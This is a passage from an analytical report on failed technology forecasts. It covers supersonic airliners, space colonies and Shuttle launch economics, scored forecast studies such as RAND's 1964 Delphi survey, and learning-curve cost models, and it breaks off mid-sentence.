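The US government has started to change the rules. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, by early December. The agency did not propose a replacement until 30 June 2026 and had not published a final rule by late 2026. Its proposal would allow any speed as long as the pressure rise at the ground stays below 0.11 psf, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. The FAA also announced plans to propose a second rule later in 2026, and under the president's order it has until June 2027 to settle noise standards for certifying the aircraft. The House has passed a bill to lift the ban, but in August Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) described it as still before Congress.

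A change in the rules would remove one obstacle for Overture, the airliner Boom plans to build, but not the problem of cost. The company says Overture will carry 60 to 80 passengers from New York to London in 3 hours 40 minutes, only slightly slower than Concorde. With so few passengers, each seat will again be expensive. Boom counts about 130 orders and pre-orders from airlines including United, American and Japan Airlines. Many of these let the airline withdraw, as the Concorde options did.

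## Space settlement: reachable places and missing technology

Space settlements were not built partly because, as with supersonic airliners, hardly anyone would pay for them. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and governments stopped sending them after 1972. But much of the technology a settlement needs also did not exist when forecasters gave their dates, and some of it still does not. A rocket that can carry two people to the Moon for three days cannot keep a community alive there.

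### From von Braun to the Hudson Institute

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun made space travel seem practical to millions of Americans through articles in *Collier's* magazine. *Man on the Moon* (von Braun, 1952) described 50 people flying to the Moon in three ships and staying for six weeks. He thought this could be done within 25 years for $500 million, plus $4 billion for a space station to launch from. The first Moon landing came eight years before his deadline, but each Apollo mission landed only two people, and the programme cost more than four times as much as his whole plan, adjusted for inflation.

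Von Braun was more cautious about Mars, at least at first. His book *The Mars Project* proposed sending 70 people in ten ships, which would take 950 cargo flights to assemble in orbit. In 1954 he wrote that people would not be ready to go for a century or more. Day's *Forever Mars* recounts that by 1962 he expected a large expedition in fifteen or twenty years. The 1962 forecast had failed by 1982, while the 1954 forecast cannot be confirmed until 2054. Day also lists publications from 1979, 1981 and 1987 with Mars dates of 1988, 1995 and 1999 in their titles, but regards those dates as marketing rather than predictions.

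Two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee chaired by the US vice president, offered President Nixon a choice of plans for the space program. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years and matched each possible landing date to a budget.

| Programme | NASA's annual budget | First crew leaves for Mars |
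|---|---|---|
| Maximum pace | Limited only by technology | 1981 |
| Option I | $8–10 billion by 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | As Option II, without the later rise for Mars | Decision deferred |
| Lowest | $2–3 billion | Never; no crewed flights after the Apollo programme |

The boldest dates came from Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University. *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) proposed colonies inside pairs of huge rotating cylinders orbiting at L5, a point as far from the Moon as from the Earth, where the gravity of the two bodies helps to keep an object in place. The first colony would house 10,000 people and could be ready in 1988. By 2008, a colony 32 kilometres long could hold up to 20 million. O'Neill called these the earliest possible dates, and they depended on work starting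 soon. *Space Colonies* (O'Neill, 1976) gave 1990 as the date for the first colony, which would pay for itself by building satellites to collect solar power and selling that power to the Earth.

NASA also commissioned scenarios from the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The optimistic scenario in *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (Brown and Kahn, 1977) put 12 Americans on the Moon in 1992 and 275 in 2000. The moderate scenario also had small lunar stations by 2000. It predicted the uses of satellites well, expecting them to take over nearly all navigation and improve weather forecasts, but it predicted human spaceflight badly. Brown and Kahn thought a few days in orbit might cost a tourist $100,000 around 2000. The first tourist to pay his own way, in 2001, reportedly spent $20 million, or about sixty times as much after inflation. *Space Ventures and Society* (Brown, 1985) had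 already postponed the moderate scenario's list of American achievements by ten years, to 2010.

### O'Neill's dependence on cheap launch

O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo. More than half, $17.3 billion, was for transport. He assumed $425 a pound, or about $940 a kilogram, to carry freight to L5, and somewhat more than twice that for passengers and for anything sent to the Moon. He had grounds for the freight figure, because engineers from NASA and Princeton had met in May 1974 and estimated $190 to $400 a pound, using reusable rockets with engines like those NASA was then developing for the Space Shuttle.

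He also planned to get 98 per cent of the colony's 500,000 tonnes from the Moon, whose weak gravity makes launching much easier. Launching everything from Earth at $425 a pound would have cost about $470 billion, or 14 times as much as Apollo. The plan therefore needed both a cheap rocket and a mine on the Moon.

Shuttle launches cost far more than O'Neill had assumed. His 1977 book put a launch at $10 million, according to an encyclopedia article reproduced on the site Knowledge (XXG). In 1981 NASA's subsidised price for commercial customers started at $38 million, and an accounting of the full cost in 1985 gave up to $180 million. Even after inflation, that upper figure is ten times O'Neill's. The Space Review compares his assumption with a later launch price nearly 25 times as high. If all O'Neill's transport prices rose by these factors and nothing else changed, the colony would cost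 far more than Apollo.

| Launch prices | Transport | Everything else | Total (billions of 1972 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As O'Neill assumed | 17 | 13 | 31 |
| Ten times as high | 173 | 13 | 186 |
| 25 times as high | 433 | 13 | 446 |

### Fifty flights a year or five

NASA expected the Shuttle to be cheap because it would fly often. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 study, used NASA's plan for 582 flights by five orbiters, the winged vehicles that carried the crew. The Shuttle flew far fewer missions than planned.

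| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total flights | 582 | 135 |
| Flights a year | About 50 | 4 or 5 on average, 9 at most |
| Flights per orbiter | 117 | 28 for *Columbia*, 39 for *Discovery* |
| Cost per flight | $10 million | Up to $180 million in 1985 |
| Cost per kilogram, with a full load of 29.5 tonnes | $340 | Up to $6,100 in 1985 |

The number of flights matters because most of the cost of a launch system does not depend on it. NASA had to pay for launch pads, control rooms and thousands of skilled staff whether the Shuttle flew or not:

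cost per flight = fixed cost per year ÷ flights per year + extra cost of each flight

Suppose the fixed cost is $400 million a year and each flight adds $2 million for fuel and parts. These figures are invented, but they give NASA's $10 million per flight at 50 flights a year.

| Flights a year | Share of fixed cost (millions) | Extra cost (millions) | Cost per flight (millions) | Cost per kilogram |
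|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8 | $2 | $10 | $340 |
| 9 | $44 | $2 | $46 | $1,600 |
| 5 | $80 | $2 | $82 | $2,800 |

A flight costs eight times as much at 5 flights a year as at 50, even with the same vehicle. The Space Task Group warned in 1969 that stretching out a programme would raise the cost of each unit and waste skilled staff.

But a shortage of flights cannot explain the whole overrun. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, at a cost per flight of $180 million, or about $100 million in 1977 dollars. Even if the planned $10 million per flight had all been fixed costs, flying nine times a year instead of 50 would have raised it only to $56 million. The 1985 figure may include items that the early estimate left out. If it does not, the remaining $45 million or so means that the Shuttle was much more expensive to run than NASA had expected.

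The low flight rate was also partly a technical failure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of an orbiter and its crew, traced the Shuttle's design to a series of political compromises. The board found that the vehicle had never met its original requirements for cost, reliability or ease of turnaround, as its summary, published by Spaceflight Now, explains. NASA could not have flown the Shuttle 50 times a year even if customers had been waiting, and it had no customers waiting at that price. By 2003 the Shuttle was too expensive to carry commercial satellites, and the law no longer allowed it to, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*.

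A better vehicle would have faced a similar problem. Brown and Kahn estimated that a large unmanned freighter would cost about $10 billion to develop, and saw that it would need a great many launches to recover that cost. Development would add $17 million to the cost of each flight if spread over 600 flights, and $167 million if spread over 60. Cheap launch needed a large market, but most of the customers forecasters had in mind, such as space factories and colonies, could not exist until launch was cheap.

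### What worked and what did not

Transport was only one of the things a settlement needed.

| Requirement | By the end of 1977 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Landing people on the Moon | Done six times | Not repeated since 1972 |
| Long stays in orbit | 84 days | 437 days for one person; a station occupied since 2000 |
| Life support that runs for years without supplies | No | No |
| Large-scale building with lunar material | No | No |
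| A rotating habitat with people living in it | No | No |
| Healthy pregnancy and childhood in low gravity | No | No |

Crews on the International Space Station recycle most of their water, but cargo ships bring their food. In the best-known attempt to live without outside supplies, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farmland and miniature wild habitats in Arizona, for two years starting in 1991. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, so the managers had to pump more in. O'Neill expected farms in space to do much better than farms on Earth. An experiment in the Philippines had fed 72 people per hectare in a nine-month growing season, and he assumed that a colony could feed 143. Growing crops for all twelve months would raise the yield only to 96, so the rest of the increase had to come from other improvements.

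His lunar supply line was just as untested. An electromagnetic track on the Moon would launch a nine-kilogram load into space every second. Running one week in four for six years, it would deliver about 430,000 tonnes, almost as much as the colony needed. By comparison, the Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil in total. O'Neill offered the track as proof that some workable method existed, not as a finished design. This was a reasonable argument that a colony was possible, but it did little to support a date only 14 years away.

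Brown and Kahn thought health might be the most critical question, and admitted they could not say whether living in space would be good or bad for people. Later experience has added to the worries. Day describes a swelling at the back of the eye that blurs astronauts' vision, sometimes permanently. Doctors had hardly noticed it before crews began making long flights. He concludes that the earliest realistic date for a Mars mission can move further into the future as researchers learn more.

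O'Neill planned to solve the problem of low gravity by rotating his first colony once every 21 seconds, which would press people against its inner wall with the same force as gravity on Earth. Settlers on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity, or on Mars, which has three eighths, would not have this protection. No one has spent more than about three days in lunar gravity, and no human has been conceived or born in space.

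A base is much easier to build than a settlement. Twelve people on the Moon, relieved every few months and supplied from Earth like the staff of an Antarctic station, would not need to grow food, mine materials or raise children. By the 1970s engineers understood most of what such a base required, but governments chose not to fund one. The forecasts of small lunar bases and von Braun's forecast of a 50-person expedition were therefore mainly deployment errors. O'Neill's forecast was a capability error, because nobody could have built a self-supporting town of 10,000 people in orbit by 1988. The usual description therefore fits only the more modest forecasts.

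### Whether money was the missing part

Supporters of settlement can argue that the technology was missing because nobody paid for it, and on Mars they have a good case. Brown and Kahn put the American space budget for 1976 at $3.4 billion in 1975 dollars, or about $2.3 billion in 1969 dollars. Option II needed $5.7 billion that year. Actual spending fell within the range of the lowest programme, under which the Space Task Group had expected crewed flight to stop. The forecast dates depended on a level of funding that was never provided, so they were never tested, as with the fusion plan of 1976.

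O'Neill also received far less money than he had asked for. In 1977 he founded the Space Studies Institute to fund research privately. In a March 1978 article, reprinted in the institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1995), he looked for a way to start manufacturing in space with the few launches he could expect.

The reply is weaker for the parts that governments did fund. Congress funded the Shuttle for decades, and it still missed its cost target by a wide margin. The International Space Station has cost well over $100 billion, and its crews have discovered medical problems as well as solving them. More money also cannot speed up some of the research. Doctors would have to follow children for about twenty years to find out whether they grow up healthy in low gravity. O'Neill's timetable had up to two million people living in space within 28 years of his article, though his colonists would have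 had normal gravity.

Money was scarce partly because the forecasters had no reliable customer. O'Neill's colonists were to live by selling solar power, but funding for research on it dried up when energy prices fell in the early 1980s. He had also hoped that by about 2000 a colonist could emigrate with a family of three for one or two years' salary. *Economics on the Space Frontier*, by Woodcock, a director of Boeing's space station programme, put the cost of sending one person to the Moon at tens of millions of dollars. Brown found little encouragement in the history of earlier frontiers. He wrote in 1985 that, on that evidence alone, the only solid hope was that space would return enough wealth, knowledge or power to those who invested in it. Settlement might still have failed for lack of settlers and sponsors even if engineers had developed all the missing technology.

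### Launch prices and lunar plans since the Shuttle

Launch has since become much cheaper. In 2024 SpaceX advertised a launch on its partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket for just under $70 million. With a load of 17.5 tonnes, that is about $4,000 a kilogram, or roughly $700 in mid-1970s money. Brown and Kahn had expected the Shuttle price to be about $660 to $880 a kilogram from 1980. Falcon 9 reached that price some decades later, but it is still at least ten times the $22 to $66 a kilogram that they thought possible by 2000.

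SpaceX also solved the problem of fixed costs by becoming its own largest customer. It launched more than 130 Falcon rockets in 2024, about as many times as the Shuttle flew in 30 years, and most of them carried satellites for the company's own internet service. The communications market made frequent launches worthwhile, and it doesn't require anyone to live in space.

Lower launch prices have not been enough to get O'Neill's colony built. The Space Review reports that he expected delivery to L5 to cost about four times as much as delivery to low orbit. At that ratio, a Falcon 9 could supply L5 for a little over twice the price in his 1974 budget, and the colony would cost about $53 billion in 1972 dollars rather than $31 billion, which is less than two Apollo programmes. Nobody is building it, because it still lacks a lunar mine, life support and a customer.

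SpaceX is developing a much larger rocket, Starship, which it intends to reuse completely. Starship made eleven test flights between April 2023 and October 2025, none of which put a working satellite into orbit. In 2017 Musk hoped to send people to Mars in 2024, but SpaceX had not sent even a cargo flight there by the end of that year.

Governments are again planning lunar bases. In December 2025 President Trump ordered NASA to return Americans to the Moon by 2028 and to have the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030. China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and, with Russia, to complete a basic research station by 2035. These bases would be small and supplied from Earth, so they would need far less new technology than O'Neill's colonies.

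## What large scored lists of forecasts show

People remember forecasts that fail badly, so the five famous cases so far cannot show how often forecasts fail or which kind of failure is more common. Long lists of forecasts are a better test, because the forecasters wrote down many predictions before anyone knew which would come true.

### The RAND Delphi study of 1964

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The experts never meet, so a famous or eloquent member cannot sway the others in person. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a Delphi study at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that forecast developments up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked or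 consulted for RAND.

Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. For most technologies, each expert's key estimate was the year by which the development was as likely as not to have happened. The table gives the median of these estimates and, where Gordon and Helmer printed it, the range covering the middle half of them. The two entries marked "by 1984" come from their summary of the world in that year.

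| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Simple, cheap contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill was on sale from 1960 |
| Automatic translation | By 1984 | – | Fluent on general text by the 2020s |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | – | Not built |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station yet |
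| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correcting some inherited defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First lasting successes reported in 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

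A median date implies only a 50 per cent chance, so some misses were to be expected. But Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels for the date by which they would be 90 per cent confident, and it was on average 1.8 times as far away. In 1964 the median forecast for fusion was 22 years away, so at the average ratio the panel would have been 90 per cent confident of having it by about 2004. The same calculation gives 2018 for general immunisation, and neither has happened.

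The experts' answers converged from round to round but did not always become more accurate. One question was originally about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced it with the question about IQ tests, then specified that the machine only had to answer printed questions. Between the last two rounds, the median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. AI systems began to do well on such tests in the 2020s, near the end of the earlier range and far outside the final one.

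Only a few questions specified a threshold. The one about genes asked about feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", while one about personality-changing drugs asked about widespread and socially accepted use. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of something that would happen gradually.

The list's success rate depends heavily on whether forecasts had to come true on time. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short retrospective published by RAND, includes automatic translation among many predictions that came true, which is fair if a forecast only has to come true eventually. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a 1964 forecast for 1984 succeeded only if the event happened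 between 1978 and 1990. By that rule, 11 of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins's team could check were successes (another of the study's tables implies 10).

The rule is strict about forecast dates that are too late as well as too early. The RAND panels expected soldiers to have light rocket weapons by 1984, but the checkers pointed out that the bazooka dated from 1942. The checkers suspected that they had misread the forecast, since the experts presumably knew about bazookas.

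### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score each forecast from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

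*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts were correct. The share was about 80 per cent for computers and communications, and no other field exceeded 50 per cent. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communications, widespread business use of computers, and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes.

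Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs were falling. Better performance makes it more likely that a machine will work by the forecast date, and lower prices make it more likely that people will buy it. Fusion researchers also made rapid technical progress, but they had no finished product whose price could fall.

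The four worst-rated forecasts include both technology that did not work and technology that was not adopted. Two predicted human hibernation, which nobody can yet induce for days, let alone months. A third predicted cheap and reasonably effective missile defence. The fourth predicted the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining. The explosives worked, and an American test in 1962 dug a crater about 100 metres deep, but few people wanted radioactive canals and harbours. Albright's scale does not separate the two kinds of failure, since "not yet" can mean that a technology does not exist or that hardly anyone uses it.

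Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, but about 45 per cent came true. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they agreed only that each innovation had a good chance. He thinks this is less likely because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were even more probable.

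It is hard to say whether 45 per cent is a poor score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items.

### What the scores measure

Mullins's study, carried out by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology for Open Philanthropy, examined 769 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team could verify the outcomes of 435, and about 35 per cent of those succeeded. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology (47 of 128) and 19 per cent for the economy (17 of 91). Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those based on expert opinion, nearly all of which came from RAND.

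Mullins reports that every method of forecasting beat an uninformed guess, but this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The guess is based on an event being equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A 20-year forecast counts as correct if the event happens within a 13-year window, so a guess would be right 13 times in 59, or 22 per cent of the time. Averaged over forecasts of different lengths, the figure is 21 per cent. With outliers removed, the expert forecasts were right 17 per cent of the time. They passed because a method failed the test only if it was significantly worse than guessing. The success rate for guessing is also set high, because the calculation assumes that every event happens within the 59 years. The comparison therefore does not settle whether the experts did better than chance.

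Mullins also concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic. That conclusion covers only the 236 forecasts that came true on a known date. Another 187 had no such date, mostly because the event had not happened, so they could not count as late. Among the expert forecasts, 19 came true, on average six years early, and 39 did not come true.

The study distinguishes forecasts that a technology will exist from forecasts that it will be adopted, but does not score them separately. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

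Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored only the first kind of claim. They collected 81 forecasts for around 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did best. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

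Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use anywhere in the world. They ignored how many armies had bought it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. Their scores therefore measure only capability errors, not deployment errors. This may be one reason their average is twice Mullins's success rate for technology, although they also gave partial credit and did not penalise technologies that arrived early.

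### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

One project did separate predictions purely about what technology could do from predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes commissioning the research group Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to answer people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they think nobody can predict the distant future. Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

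The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last column is the difference between Karnofsky's totals and his figures for technology alone.

| Writer | Correct, technology alone | Correct, technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
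| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were more accurate about what machines would be able to do than about what people would do with them. This fits the idea that adoption is an extra step at which a forecast can fail, but it is only modest evidence, because the two groups contain different predictions and one group may have been harder. Arb did the work in about eight weeks. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the writer's dated predictions.

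The sorting is also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel "is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and added, "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a forecast of commercial travel between planets and marked it wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein meant the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it, and so was right. Arb's data collector replied that "C.O.D." suggests an ordinary consumer buying something cheap and routine. The reader answered that nobody would add "when you pay for it" unless the price was a serious obstacle.

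Heinlein's other writing supports both sides. In 1949 he also predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. That prediction appears in a passage about hospitals on the Moon for old people, which suggests that he meant mass travel in that case. But the C.O.D. line has no such context, and in 1965 he commented that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", so he evidently counted government programmes. The reader conceded that this created a new problem, since governments had paid and still nobody had travelled to another planet.

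If Heinlein meant that people would take holidays on Mars, he made a forecast about adoption, and it failed. If he meant that enough money would buy the trip, he made a conditional forecast about capability, which is untested because nobody has paid for a crewed flight to Mars.

### Sorting fourteen misses

None of these studies counts capability and deployment errors separately. The table does so for 14 RAND forecasts that missed their dates. The selection and labels are this report's own, the sample is small, and other people would sort some of the forecasts differently. Where Gordon and Helmer printed no median date, the table uses 1984 or 2000, depending on which year's summary of the world included the forecast.

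| Forecast | Position on the due date | First threshold missed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation, 1984 | Reliable only in narrow subjects, such as weather bulletins | Demonstration | Capability |
| Effective missile defence, 1984 | No system could stop a large attack | Demonstration | Capability |
| Fusion power, 1986 | Fusion released less energy than the heating used | Demonstration | Capability |
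| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests, 1990 | No program could understand the range of questions | Demonstration | Capability |
| Regional weather control, 1990 | Cloud seeding had small, uncertain effects | Demonstration | Capability |
| Making rocket propellant on the Moon, 1990 | Nobody had mined the Moon | Demonstration | Capability |
| General immunisation, 1994 | Separate vaccines for separate diseases | Demonstration | Capability |
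| People on Mars, 2000 | No suitable ship or proven life support | Demonstration | Capability |
| Commercial ballistic travel, 2000 | Rockets could fly the distance, but not as a safe, affordable service | Demonstration or cost parity | Mixed |
| Permanent lunar base, 1984 | Mostly understood, but no government would pay | Demonstration | Mainly deployment |
| Nuclear rocket engines, 1984 | Tested on the ground by 1969, then cancelled | Adoption | Mainly deployment |
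| Advanced teaching machines in general use, 1984 | Worked, but cost too much for most schools | Cost parity | Deployment |
| Large-scale ocean farming, 2000 | Fish farms worked but supplied little of the world's food | Cost parity | Deployment |
| New minerals from the ocean floor, 2000 | Trials in the 1970s raised ore that was cheaper to mine on land | Cost parity | Deployment |

Capability errors outnumber deployment errors by eight to five, with one mixed case, but the difference is too small to rely on. Blaming the lack of a Mars landing mainly on money would make it seven to six. If a technology does not "work" until it is affordable, the last three rows would move to the capability count, making it eleven to two.

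The kind of error a list shows depends as much on the wording of its questions as on the technologies. The three clearest deployment errors, which are the last three forecasts in the table, all came from questions about use or profit. The panels had to say when teaching machines would be in "widespread use", and when ocean farming and mining would be "economically useful". Most of the capability errors came from questions about whether something could be done. A list made by asking scientists mainly about breakthroughs will therefore contain mainly capability errors, even if most of the breakthroughs would have had few customers.

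## What separates the two kinds of error, and where the division breaks down

The table applies the three thresholds of demonstration, cost parity and adoption to the cases so far and adds nuclear submarines and power stations for comparison.

| Forecast | Demonstration | Cost parity | Adoption | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do any human job by 1980 | No | No | No | Programs did not generalise |
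| Fusion power by 1975 | No | No | No | Plasmas lost heat too fast |
| Nuclear merchant fleets | Yes, 1962 | No | No | Running costs exceeded the oil saved |
| Nuclear bombers | No | No | No | Weight of shielding |
| Nuclear rocket engines by 1984 | On the ground, 1969 | Untested | No | Nobody funded a Mars mission |
| Nuclear cars (no date given) | No | No | No | No light enough reactor or shielding |
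| Nuclear submarines | Yes, 1955 | No rival under water | Yes | Nothing |
| 1,200 gigawatts of US nuclear power by 2000 | Yes, 1950s | In some places and periods | A twelfth of the forecast | Rising building costs, slower growth in demand |
| 350 Concordes by 1980 | Yes, 1976 | No | 14 aircraft | Heavy fuel use, few seats |
| 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990 | No | No | No | Excess weight, then loss of funding |
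| Small lunar base by 2000 | No | No rival | No | No government would pay |
| Self-supporting colony in orbit by 1988 | No | No | No | No lunar mine, life support or cheap launch |

None of these technologies failed to find buyers after becoming as cheap and reliable as its rival, with the partial exception of power stations. The submarine, the clearest success, had no rival that could stay under water for as long. Most of the deployment errors were therefore about price, so the division between the two kinds of error depends on whether a machine that costs too much counts as working.

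### Whether an unaffordable machine works

As with the fruit picker, "works" has a loose definition, that the technology has been demonstrated at any cost, and a strict one, that it costs no more than what it would replace. Large surveys of AI researchers use something close to the strict definition.

| Forecast | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence, fusion, nuclear bombers and cars, American supersonic airliner, orbital colony | Capability | Capability |
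| Nuclear merchant ships | Deployment | Capability |
| Concorde | Deployment | Capability |
| Nuclear power stations | Deployment | Mixed, because costs varied by country and decade |
| Nuclear rocket engines | Mainly deployment | Unclear, because nobody has flown the mission by any method |
| Small lunar base | Mainly deployment | None, because there is no rival to compare |

The strict definition leaves no clear deployment errors. It puts Concorde in the same class as fusion power stations, which nobody has built. It also makes a technology's classification depend on how good its competitors are. When Boeing's 747 cut the cost of flying each passenger, Concorde fell further from cost parity, although Concorde itself was no worse than before.

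The loose definition has the opposite fault. An airline executive who heard in 1967 that supersonic airliners would soon work would have assumed that "work" included a price airlines could afford.

The forecaster's own wording sometimes shows which kind of error occurred. President Kennedy wanted an American aircraft with operating costs comparable to those of subsonic jets. If Boeing had built one that flew well but cost twice as much to run, missing his target would still have been a capability error. The Concorde partners made a deployment error because their aircraft did what they had promised but their sales forecast was wrong. When a forecaster mentions no price, giving separate dates for demonstration and cost parity is more useful than arguing over how to classify the error.

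### Costs that fall with use

Separate dates do not remove every difficulty, because the date of cost parity can depend on adoption. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses his formula to estimate what later fusion plants might cost:

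*Y* = *aX*ᵇ

*X* is the number of units built so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *Y* is the cost per unit at that point. The exponent *b* is negative if costs fall. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the share of the cost that a doubling removes, known as the learning rate, is:

learning rate = 1 − 2ᵇ

According to *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), 20 per cent is a common rate in industry, though rates vary widely. Suppose the first unit of a machine costs $100 million, and a rival that does the same job costs $40 million.

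| Units built | Cost per unit at a 20% learning rate (millions) | Cost per unit at a 10% learning rate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $80 | $90 |
| 4 | $64 | $81 |
| 16 | $41 | $66 |
| 64 | $26 | $53 |
| 512 | $13 | $39 |

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the new machine becomes cheaper than its rival at the 18th unit. A manufacturer that matched the rival's price from the start would lose about $250 million before then. At 10 per cent, the machine does not match its rival's cost until about the 415th unit, after losses of about $2.9 billion. If nobody covers those losses, the machine stays expensive, and people may later conclude that it could never have been cheap.

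Solar panels had enough early buyers for their price to fall as production grew. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price fell from $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while total capacity doubled about 21 times. The price therefore fell by an average of about 24 per cent with each doubling, a figure known as the learning rate. The average rate across several studies is 20 per cent. But most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power stations, have not become steadily cheaper as manufacturers made more of them.

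It is also hard to show that use causes costs to fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's gave the best forecasts, but a formula based only on the passage of time did almost as well. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If a product's cost falls by 10 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to production, while its total production doubles every two years, the data will still show a learning rate of 19 per cent.

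The Second World War provides a better test of whether production lowers costs, because the war, not falling prices, drove orders for weapons. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and progress independent of production contributed roughly equally to falling costs. A technology that few people buy may therefore still become cheaper, but more slowly.

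Costs can also rise with use. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115 per cent from 107 American reactors, meaning that building costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Industry forecasts had assumed that costs would fall by 1 to 10 per cent. Costs rose even within each of the four most widely built standard designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. The technology itself does not fully explain this. Costs fell almost throughout South Korea's programme, and for more than a decade in the United States before the 1970s (Breakthrough Institute, *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*).

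More sales would have made Concorde cheaper, but probably not cheap enough. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the 350th aircraft would have cost about 40 per cent as much to build as the 20th and last. But it would still have burned about three times as much fuel per seat as a 747, because building more of an aircraft does not reduce its drag. A later model might have burned less, but hardly as little as a 747. Nuclear merchant ships would have gained more from being built in larger numbers, since ten ships could have shared the yard that served only the *Savannah*.

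### Forecasts that depended on money

A conditional forecast fails only if its condition is met and the predicted event still does not happen. The 1976 fusion plan and the Space Task Group's dates for Mars depended on budgets that were never provided, so "untested" describes them better than either kind of error.

An untested forecast can still mislead people about what will actually happen, because they also need to know how likely the money is:

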